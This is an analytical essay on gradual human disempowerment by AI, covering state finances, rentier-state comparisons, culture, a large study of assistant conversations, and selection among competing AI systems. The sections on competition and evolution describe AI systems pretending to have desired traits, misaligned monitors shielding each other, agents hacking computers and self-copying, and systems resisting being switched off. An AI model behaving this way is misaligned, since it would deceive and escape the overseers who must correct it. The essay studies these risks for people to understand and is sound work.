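Governments need people, as AI systems do today. A ruler who treats people badly enough may lose taxpayers, soldiers and officials who would be hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. They think AI could end this dependence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

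### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions in line in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do the work and thinking without which the institutions couldn't run.
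3. As AI takes over that work, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate steering loses force too.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people become disempowered.

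Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because a long chain of farmers, transport workers and baristas wants their money. Most customers have that money because somebody pays them to work. If AI did that work instead, the chain could stop serving them without anyone wishing them harm.

People would also lose some of their deliberate influence. A boycott does little damage if people account for a small part of spending, and a strike does little if AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. People could still vote, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring them.

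Employers would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival. A company that employs people must also pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, but few such obligations apply when it uses AI. The change could even begin before AI can do a job, because students won't spend years learning a skill they expect to become worthless, and companies won't pay to teach it. The resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to automate.

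Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. They add that South Korea and Taiwan, while under authoritarian rule, had to invest in educating their people, and that this helped both become democracies two generations later.

But democracies also support people who will never be able to work, so dependence can't fully explain why governments support their citizens. Laws and moral habits must account for some of this support, and they might last after most people stopped being useful. Nobody knows how long, since they have only ever existed in societies that needed most of their members.

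### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They reproduce a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that these taxes could raise, as a fraction of GDP:

*w* / (1 + ε*w*)

Here *w* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. If the labour share collapsed, governments would have to tax something else.

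Irwin and colleagues suggest a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies charge for. Companies would owe a percentage of what they bill customers, such as 10 cents on each dollar. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, and the country where they used the AI would collect it, so countries without data centres would also benefit.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic about public finances. If AI increases production, income and spending, governments will collect more revenue without raising tax rates, and they can spend it on schools, health care and roads. That may well be true, but a government that can afford to look after people may still have little reason to. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded by AI profits would care less whether its people were educated and productive. A token tax would give the government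 some interest in consumers having money to spend, but if the government had to give them that money, it would get only part of it back.

Governments also depend on people to enforce their orders, which Kulveit and colleagues say restrains them in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the families and communities its soldiers and police come from, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance weaken both restraints, and a state that could predict unrest might stop protests before they grew.

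*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives reasons why such a ruler might still be insecure. AI agents have no loyalty or sense of honour for the state to appeal to, and outsiders could hack them. Authoritarian governments that justify their rule by economic growth could also face a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens. Hacking seems a more serious danger than angry citizens, who would struggle to persuade automated police to change sides. A cautious ruler might keep human soldiers as a safeguard against the machines, and those soldiers would then have some leverage.

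Civil servants interpret rules as well as apply them, and sometimes make an exception for the person in front of them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI administration might bring better services, less crime and less petty corruption. But politicians might come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People who wanted to check that advice might need more AI to understand it.

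An agency in this position could still have the legal authority to switch off its systems but be unable to do its job without them. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping independent backup systems, maintaining staff expertise, and rehearsing the switch to the backups. These precautions cost money every year and look wasteful while they go unused.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects governments to neglect such precautions. Visible crises would use up the money and staff meant for prevention, and experts would leave. Officials would see human deliberation as an expensive delay and delegate more, so the people who remained would get less practice at making decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions decline past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. The mechanism is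 plausible, but the timelines aren't worth much as forecasts because they come from the simulation's assumptions, not from data about any government.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on money that their people don't earn for them. Political scientists call these rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a precedent for states funded by AI. People who pay no tax tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

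Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison but overstate it, writing that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state gives citizens free schooling and health care and employs many of them. These two monarchies are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote their rulers out.

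The comparison fails for Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it began producing oil in the 1970s and has remained one. It still taxes its people heavily and saves much of its oil income in a public fund. Alaska is an even clearer exception. It abolished its income tax in 1980, relied mainly on oil revenue for decades and pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but Alaskans still elect their government, and federal law and courts protect their right to do so.

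These exceptions suggest that strong democratic institutions can survive a large inflow of outside money if they exist before it arrives, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But the comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, because oil replaces only people's taxes and not their work. Norway still needs people to teach, nurse, police and fight, and even the harshest oil monarchy needs guards. If AI replaced both taxes and work, a government would depend less on its people than any oil state has.

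The Gulf states also weaken the claim that being needed gives people influence. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and those economies would collapse without them. But foreign workers have little leverage there unless they organise, because they can't vote and employers can replace any one of them with another.

### Ideas that spread without serving people

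Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture, which they take to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat these as competing variants that spread when people copy them. Some spread because they are useful, such as recipes or ways to settle disputes, and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses, as many conspiracy theories do. But an idea that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which has limited how harmful a successful idea can be.

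Ideas need people to spread, which limits how much they can harm the people who believe them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even while it harmed its believers. AI systems could also try out new versions of an idea much faster than societies learn to resist them. People took years to learn to distrust spam emails, for example.

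People already use AI as an author, an adviser and a companion. As an author, it costs little and can tailor a story to one reader. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, which reported that readers couldn't distinguish AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. As an adviser, AI helps determine which news, products and opinions people come across. As a companion, it offers patience and affection that people can't always get from each other. Its role as a companion may matter most for culture in the long run, because people work out what they value partly by talking and arguing with others.

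Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early example of an idea that spread partly through machines. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The persona did little harm, and companies have modified their products to suppress it. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another, but people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so it doesn't show that culture can already evolve without people.

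In *Memetic Capture* (2026), Sahoo argues that cultural loss is especially dangerous because it is hard to notice. People know when they can't find work, but they may not notice that their values have changed, because they judge the change by their new values. But this argument could explain away almost any evidence. If people said they were happy with AI-made culture, a believer could take that as a sign of how badly it had affected them. Every generation also has tastes that its grandparents would have disliked.

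Sahoo's proposed index partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on how people feel. It would combine the share of popular works that people create, the share of recommendations that people make, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and the diversity of AI-made culture. An average could hide a serious loss in one part. If the four parts had equal weight and the share of recommendations made by people fell from 60% to 20%, the total would fall by only 10 points. Sahoo therefore wants a regulator to step in when any single part falls quickly. Nobody has yet calculated the index for a real country.

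### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects people's own judgement. It is based on an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

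A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. One AI model removed conversations where this risk was barely relevant, such as requests for help with code. A stronger model rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

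| What the conversation might distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for all moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

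Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In some conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and some of them went on to end relationships or confront people. In about 1 in 5,600, users appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant.

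Claude mostly didn't push people into this. Users asked it what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the answer. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Users who seemed to regret an action gave lower ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. At least for beliefs, this fits Sahoo's worry about losses that people don't notice.

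User approval matters because companies use it to train their assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like and helps steer training. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, meaning ones that take over the user's judgement. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. So this training method neither strongly encourages such replies nor reliably discourages them.

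Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in AI, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have become a smaller part of the sample as models made fewer of them.

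Other important limits are that the study covers one company's product, looks at each conversation separately and relies on AI models to judge subjective matters. Two of its four authors list Anthropic, which sells Claude, as their affiliation, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had reasons to be biased in either direction.

It also measures something much narrower than a loss of dominance. How well people understand their situation doesn't determine how much power they have, since a badly deluded president can still command an army and a powerless prisoner may understand his situation perfectly. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are connected, because workers who let AI make their choices may outcompete those who don't, even before AI replaces people outright. Important work would then gradually reflect human values less. The study doesn't test this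 idea, and most of its worrying cases concern private life.

### How losses reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. A healthy institution could correct a failing one, for example if a democratic state taxed AI companies and shared out the money. But companies can also influence the state, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its profits to shape public policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that when one institution rescues another, the problem may only move elsewhere.

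Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it raises 18 from wages and 8 from profits. AI then triples output to 300, while total wages fall to 30 and profits rise to 270. At the same tax rates, the government collects 9 from wages and 54 from profits. Its revenue rises from 26 to 63, and the share from profits rises from 31% to 86%.

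The government uses 33 of this to pay everyone an income. If households own few shares, they have 54 to spend after tax, up from 42, so people are better off on average. But 61% of their spending money now comes from the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this reverses the economic leverage that people used to have over the state.

Suppose the largest AI companies threaten to build their next data centres abroad unless the government lets AI systems decide benefit claims and court cases without human review. In the past, ministers would have had to worry about a strike by clerks and lawyers, but such a strike would now achieve little. The companies' taxes pay for everyone's income, and many voters don't want to put that income at risk, so the government gives in.

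Most people get their news and advice from the same companies' assistants, which describe the new courts, perhaps accurately, as faster and fairer. After some years, few people know anyone who has judged a case, and human judges begin to seem old-fashioned or even unfair. No party campaigns to bring them back. Other professions lose their legal protection in the same way, wages fall further, and the government depends even more on the companies.

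None of these steps requires an AI system to disobey or anyone to plan the outcome, but people could interrupt the process at several points. The government could tax profits more heavily and build up a public fund, as Norway did with oil. The threat to move abroad would fail if other countries had similar rules. Voters might also object to automated courts while their objections still counted. Irwin and colleagues want new taxes in place early, before governments lose their incentive to protect people.

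### Rule by AI and rule by a few people

The same chain of events could put AI systems in charge, or a few people who control them. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the debate is about the second outcome, but they think the first deserves attention too, because AI systems may do so much work so quickly that nobody can closely oversee it.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people's decisions prevail when their systems recommend something else. If a president orders an automated army to stand down and it does, a human is in charge, even if other people have no say. But no human is really in charge if the president, ministers and generals all sign whatever their systems recommend because none of them can judge it.

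Ordinary people would lose the same sources of influence whether AI or a few people ruled, but the remedies differ. AI that reliably obeys its owners makes rule by AI less likely but could make rule by a few people more likely, because it would carry out a dictator's orders that human soldiers might refuse. Rule by a few could also turn into rule by AI. A small group that had dismissed its civil servants would have hardly anyone left to check its systems' reports, and competition with other states would push it to let the systems act faster than it could follow.

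### Conflict and resistance

People in these scenarios resist very little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, losses also provoke opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Jedlička notes, protesters have gone on hunger strike against AI, activists have tried to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters have struck for rules on its use. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals.

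Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could instead prevent the outcome people fear. He uses the term social singularity for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the AI exists. He expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Disempowerment might therefore not be global, although Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be.

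This is a fair criticism of how smooth the scenario is, but Kulveit and colleagues do argue that resistance will become less effective as the state needs people less and can predict unrest better. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People have a good chance of changing the outcome if they resist while employers and governments still need them, but may have very little chance if they wait until AI has replaced most workers and police.

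Jedlička's historical examples partly support the other side. The British government sent soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Irwin and colleagues report that real wages stagnated from 1790 to 1830 while output per worker grew quickly. Workers later won higher pay and the vote, but by then the new factories needed them, and advanced AI might not create a similar need for workers.

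Psychology offers mixed support for the hope that people would resist. Jedlička cites evidence that people who feel they are losing a freedom try to get it back, so they might rebel against machines that managed their lives. But the users in Sharma and colleagues' study mostly asked for direction and liked getting it. Jedlička allows for this and expects a conflict between people attached to AI and people who reject it. He also concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before any revolt came.

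Events in 2026 offer some support for his idea that expectations can change the course of AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development should be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect in January 2027, and WXXI News reports that a state commission is examining how AI affects workers. These events happened while the labour share was still close to its historical level.

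Other events in the same year fit Kulveit and colleagues' account of competitive pressure. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to taking only one of the three steps on its own, which was to use outside evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

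On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" and reported the same day that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures might help catch an AI system that breaks the rules. But they wouldn't slow gradual disempowerment much, because companies could keep all of them while obedient AI systems replaced most workers in businesses and governments.

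## Competition and selection among AI systems

Competition gives employers and governments a reason to replace people with AI and also affects which AI systems they use. Companies copy and improve the systems that do well and retire the rest. If the systems that spread most are those that take over the most decisions, or leave the least for people, humans could lose their dominance without anyone choosing this.

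### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection can happen without genes or living things, as long as a population meets three conditions given by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Its members differ from one another (variation), they pass on their characteristics (retention), and some spread more than others because of those characteristics (differential fitness). Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all three.

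Variation is common among AI systems because companies offer many models, and customers give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions. Retention is also common, since a company can copy a model exactly and build its next one with much of the same code and data. Some models get millions of users, while others disappear within months.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept all this but point out that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and AI development differs from the typical case. Living things get much of their variation from copying errors. The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and repairs then remove at least 99% of these mistakes. Copies of a model are normally identical, so most variation comes from changes people make deliberately. Engineers, not earlier models,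 produce new models such as GPT-5, and they borrow ideas from rival companies and replace whole designs at once.

These differences don't rule out selection. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. By that standard, a bank that replaces one supplier's model with an unrelated one still takes part in selection. But selection builds complex traits only if later systems inherit much from earlier ones.

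### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition could weaken safety measures until selection largely determines what AI systems are like. He also argues that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning that the most successful systems will pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

He describes how this could happen through ordinary business decisions. A company has an AI system write adverts from detailed instructions while an employee checks the results. After a year with few corrections, the company drops the checks and just asks the system for a new campaign. Broader tasks require broader permissions, so the system gets a bank account, control over other AI systems, and eventually the power to hire and fire. Companies that insist on supervising everything fall behind, as do countries whose armies insist on it.

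Competition also rewards looser rules. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's system can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. Systems that persuade people not to switch them off, or that become essential to a power grid, will also tend to last longer. Hendrycks adds that once AI systems develop their own successors, many generations of AI could pass in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

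The advantage of looser rules depends on enforcement. If breaking the law raises annual profit by 5% but carries a 10% chance of a fine equal to a year's profit, a company that obeys the law does better on average. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where harmful conduct is hard to detect or the penalties are small.

Hendrycks also considers why animals sometimes help each other. They may be related, or the helper may get help in return. Boudry and Friederich report that he doubts kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every respect. His doubt seems reasonable, since people who had lost their leverage could offer little in return.

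Hendrycks contrasts this with an optimistic story in which one laboratory invents human-level AI, makes it safe and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete. Its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly every AI system in the world. He thinks this is highly improbable. Several companies in the United States and China are now competing to build the best models, so it looks no more likely than it did in 2023.

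His argument about delegation doesn't depend on AI systems being selfish, since companies have the same reason to stop supervising an obedient system. To that extent, it describes a form of gradual disempowerment.

### How quickly a small share could grow

Suppose AI systems direct 1% of the world's resources and people direct the other 99%. If AI-directed resources grow by 30% a year and human-directed resources by 3%, the ratio between them after *t* years is

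(1/99) × (1.30/1.03)<sup>*t*</sup>.

This reaches 1 after about 20 years. In the table, the world's resources at the start equal 100.

| Years | Human-directed resources | AI-directed resources | AI-directed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 9% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 52% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 92% |
| 40 | 323 | 36,119 | 99% |

People in this example end up with more than three times what they had, but they direct less than 1% of the total, even though nobody steals anything or starts a fight.

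This result depends mainly on the assumption that the gap in growth rates lasts. If the gap closed after ten years, the AI systems' share would stay at about 9%. If their resources grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, they would take 42 years to reach half, and at 4% they would take more than 470. The starting share matters much less. If they began with 0.1% instead of 1%, they would reach half only ten years later.

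There are good reasons to doubt that a gap of 27 percentage points could last for decades. If it did, the world would have more than 360 times its original resources by year 40, which would take enormous amounts of energy and materials. The amount of land is fixed, so AI systems could direct more of it only if people sold it or handed over its management. But these limits protect people's share only if they slow AI-directed growth more than human-directed growth.

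The example also assumes that the proceeds of AI-directed activity stay under AI direction. If human owners withdrew about 21% of those resources each year and directed them personally, the remainder would grow by only 3% a year, and the AI-directed share wouldn't rise. But after a decade, owners who withdrew nothing would have about ten times as much in AI-run businesses as owners who started with the same amount and made these withdrawals. Competition can therefore also select for owners who interfere least.

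### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions apply to bred animals as well as wild ones, but selection usually produces selfishness only where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dog breeders often kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. People similarly decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire, so a model that openly deceived or resisted its makers would be unlikely to have successors.

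Biologists usually consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

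Hendrycks might answer that competition forces companies to select for things they don't want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers don't want to die and an accident can ruin a company. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced.

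They concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, because it has many more uses, and therefore many more ways to go wrong, and because engineers understand much less about what happens inside it. They don't think this makes selection blind, because farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, although this breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

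The comparison with domestication is a good reply to the claim that competition will produce selfish AI, but it is much less reassuring about dominance. Airlines became safer because the people who died in crashes were their customers. When a company hands decisions to AI, it gets most of the savings, while the loss of human influence is spread across everyone, so its customers have little reason to object. Many of them also want systems that need less supervision. Obedient AI systems could therefore come to direct most of the economy. Humans would still be dominant, but only as long as they could take those decisions back, much as farmers remain in charge of livestock that outweigh them.

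A sufficiently capable AI might also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI with a selfish reason to pretend must already be selfish, so pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is correct, but the motive could have another source, such as the instrumental reasons for seeking power that Carlsmith describes. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this possibility rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. It is harder to dismiss now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers to pass a test. Whatever the source of the motive, selection by testers would remove only the systems they caught pretending.

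### When misaligned variants spread

Domestication works only if breeders reliably find and remove the animals they don't want. Mohseni calculates how reliable they would have to be in the part of his model that deals with competition among AI systems. He assumes that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share *x*<sub>a</sub> and keeps the rest. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability *q* and then remove a fraction σ of its resources. The expected sanction is σ*q*, and misaligned variants spread when

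σ*q* < *x*<sub>a</sub>.

Suppose aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to humans and keep 80%. Without sanctions, misaligned variants keep everything, so the ratio of misaligned to aligned variants rises by 25% in each round of growth. Starting from 1% of the population, misaligned variants would make up half of it after about 21 rounds. If monitors catch 60% of them and remove half of their resources, the expected sanction is 30%, so misaligned variants keep only 70% on average and die out. If monitors catch just 30%, the expected sanction falls to 15%, and misaligned variants spread.

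More generous AI systems therefore need stricter protection from competition. An expected sanction of 0.3 is enough to protect aligned variants that leave humans 0.2, but not those that leave humans 0.4. Humans could lose very well-aligned AI to competition sooner than they would lose a less generous kind.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, Mohseni assumes that misaligned ones don't report each other. The expected sanction then becomes 0.3 × (1 − *z*), where *z* is the misaligned fraction of the population, and it equals 0.2 when *z* is one third. Misaligned variants still die out when they make up 30% of the population, where the sanction is 0.21, but they take over at 40%, where it is 0.18. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. This may be hard at scale, because people can't read everything that AI systems produce, and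 companies already use some models to check others.

Sanctions in this model include any loss that a misaligned variant suffers, such as when developers retire it or customers leave. Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is therefore about the size of σ*q*. Boudry and Friederich expect it to stay high because companies, customers and regulators all want obedient AI, while Hendrycks expects competition and deception to lower it.

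The model's assumption about growth doesn't describe AI today. An AI system now gets more chips when its owner expects it to earn money, not when it keeps resources for itself, and a system that gave customers nothing would soon lose its chips. The result applies better to a later economy in which AI systems control their own resources or their owners let them reinvest almost everything.

### AI as an evolutionary transition

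A few biologists think AI could be part of a major evolutionary transition, a change in the kinds of things that evolve. Earlier examples include the origins of complex cells and insect societies. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of these transitions, argue in a 2026 paper that AI may soon be able to evolve. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

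Ecosystem scenarios already occur in closed experiments. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and over many generations parasites appear, followed by parasites of those parasites. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and keeps promising versions for further changes. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a case of breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

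They also disagree about whether breeders can stay in control. Müller and his co-authors point out that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect who is in charge. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which gives people control over animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess programs do show that a system can become more skilled without becoming more ambitious, but they only choose moves, while companies want agents that can work alone for days with access to money and other computers.

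When developers publish their AI models, many people can copy and modify them, not just a few laboratories. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval agriculture, in which thousands of farmers bred crops for their own purposes, and thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. He may be right about most systems, but a type that can spread without anyone's help needs to appear only once.

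AI systems could also take useful traits from one another. Boudry and Friederich think this makes their evolution less Darwinian, because lines of descent become tangled. But Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports a worry from the 2026 paper that an AI system might work out what it needs to survive, find the code and add it, much as bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different bacteria. This could be much faster than waiting for a lucky mutation, whether or not it counts as natural selection.

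*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding AI systems can go wrong even under full human control, because testers mostly observe what a complex system does and can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 100,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A service that uses the system for 100 million tasks a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

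Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Self-copying is one requirement for uncontrolled evolution. Evolution would also require the copies to have heritable differences that affected how widely they spread, over many generations. Investigators have not reported any such descendants of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

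In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current models aren't in a feedback loop that would select for deception, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This goes too far, because companies train assistants partly on what users approve of, and Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. A model that misled people while pleasing them could therefore influence its successors, even if it had no interest in doing so.

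Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous. Boudry thinks this will plausibly happen at some point, by accident or malice, and that such systems would be very hard to eradicate. Imperfect attempts to delete them would leave the copies that were best at evading deletion, just as antibiotics leave the bacteria that resist them. But he expects a stalemate like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all of their prey.

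Boudry admits that humans are an exception, since they hunted several large animals to extinction. He answers that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, which people would use to hunt it down. That might well work, but people would then rely on AI guards, and in Mohseni's model such protection fails once too many guards are misaligned. A stalemate between the two kinds of AI could also leave people alive but with little say in how either behaved.

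Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The centre reports that he and his co-authors want humans to keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and ecology until someone defines it in measurable terms. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its ability to evolve, as well as testing what the model can do.

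Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a different transition, in which humans and AI become one evolutionary unit. In a passage reproduced in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that as humans and AI come to depend more on each other, selection could act on them as a group. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. Under such selection, a company or country whose people and AI systems worked closely together might displace those whose people worked alone.

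The idea is speculative, as the institute acknowledges. Humans and AI systems don't reproduce together, and a child can grow up to use models unrelated to the ones its parents used. Such a merger also might not preserve human dominance. According to a press release on the news service idw, many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

### What competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that further evolution under unchecked competition could eliminate everything people value, while continuing to produce complex and intelligent systems. People easily assume otherwise because evolution has so far produced minds that enjoy music, friendship and jokes.

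In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploaded minds hand over parts of their thinking to specialised software that does it more cheaply. Each replacement makes sense, but eventually there may be no conscious mind left. In another, minds remain conscious but give up play, humour and love because these take time away from work. Bostrom suggests these activities may have evolved partly as displays that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. Minds that could inspect each other's abilities directly would have less use for such displays.

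Competition can nearly eliminate minds that spend even a small share of their income on enjoyment. Suppose one kind of mind spends 10% of its income on things it enjoys, while another reinvests everything, and each grows in proportion to what it reinvests. If they begin in equal numbers, the first kind makes up less than 1% of the population after 44 rounds. The calculation assumes that enjoyment brings no advantage. Among humans it often does, since people who never rest tend to work badly and friends help each other. It is unknown whether the same would be true of minds that could edit their own needs. Bostrom presents his scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts.

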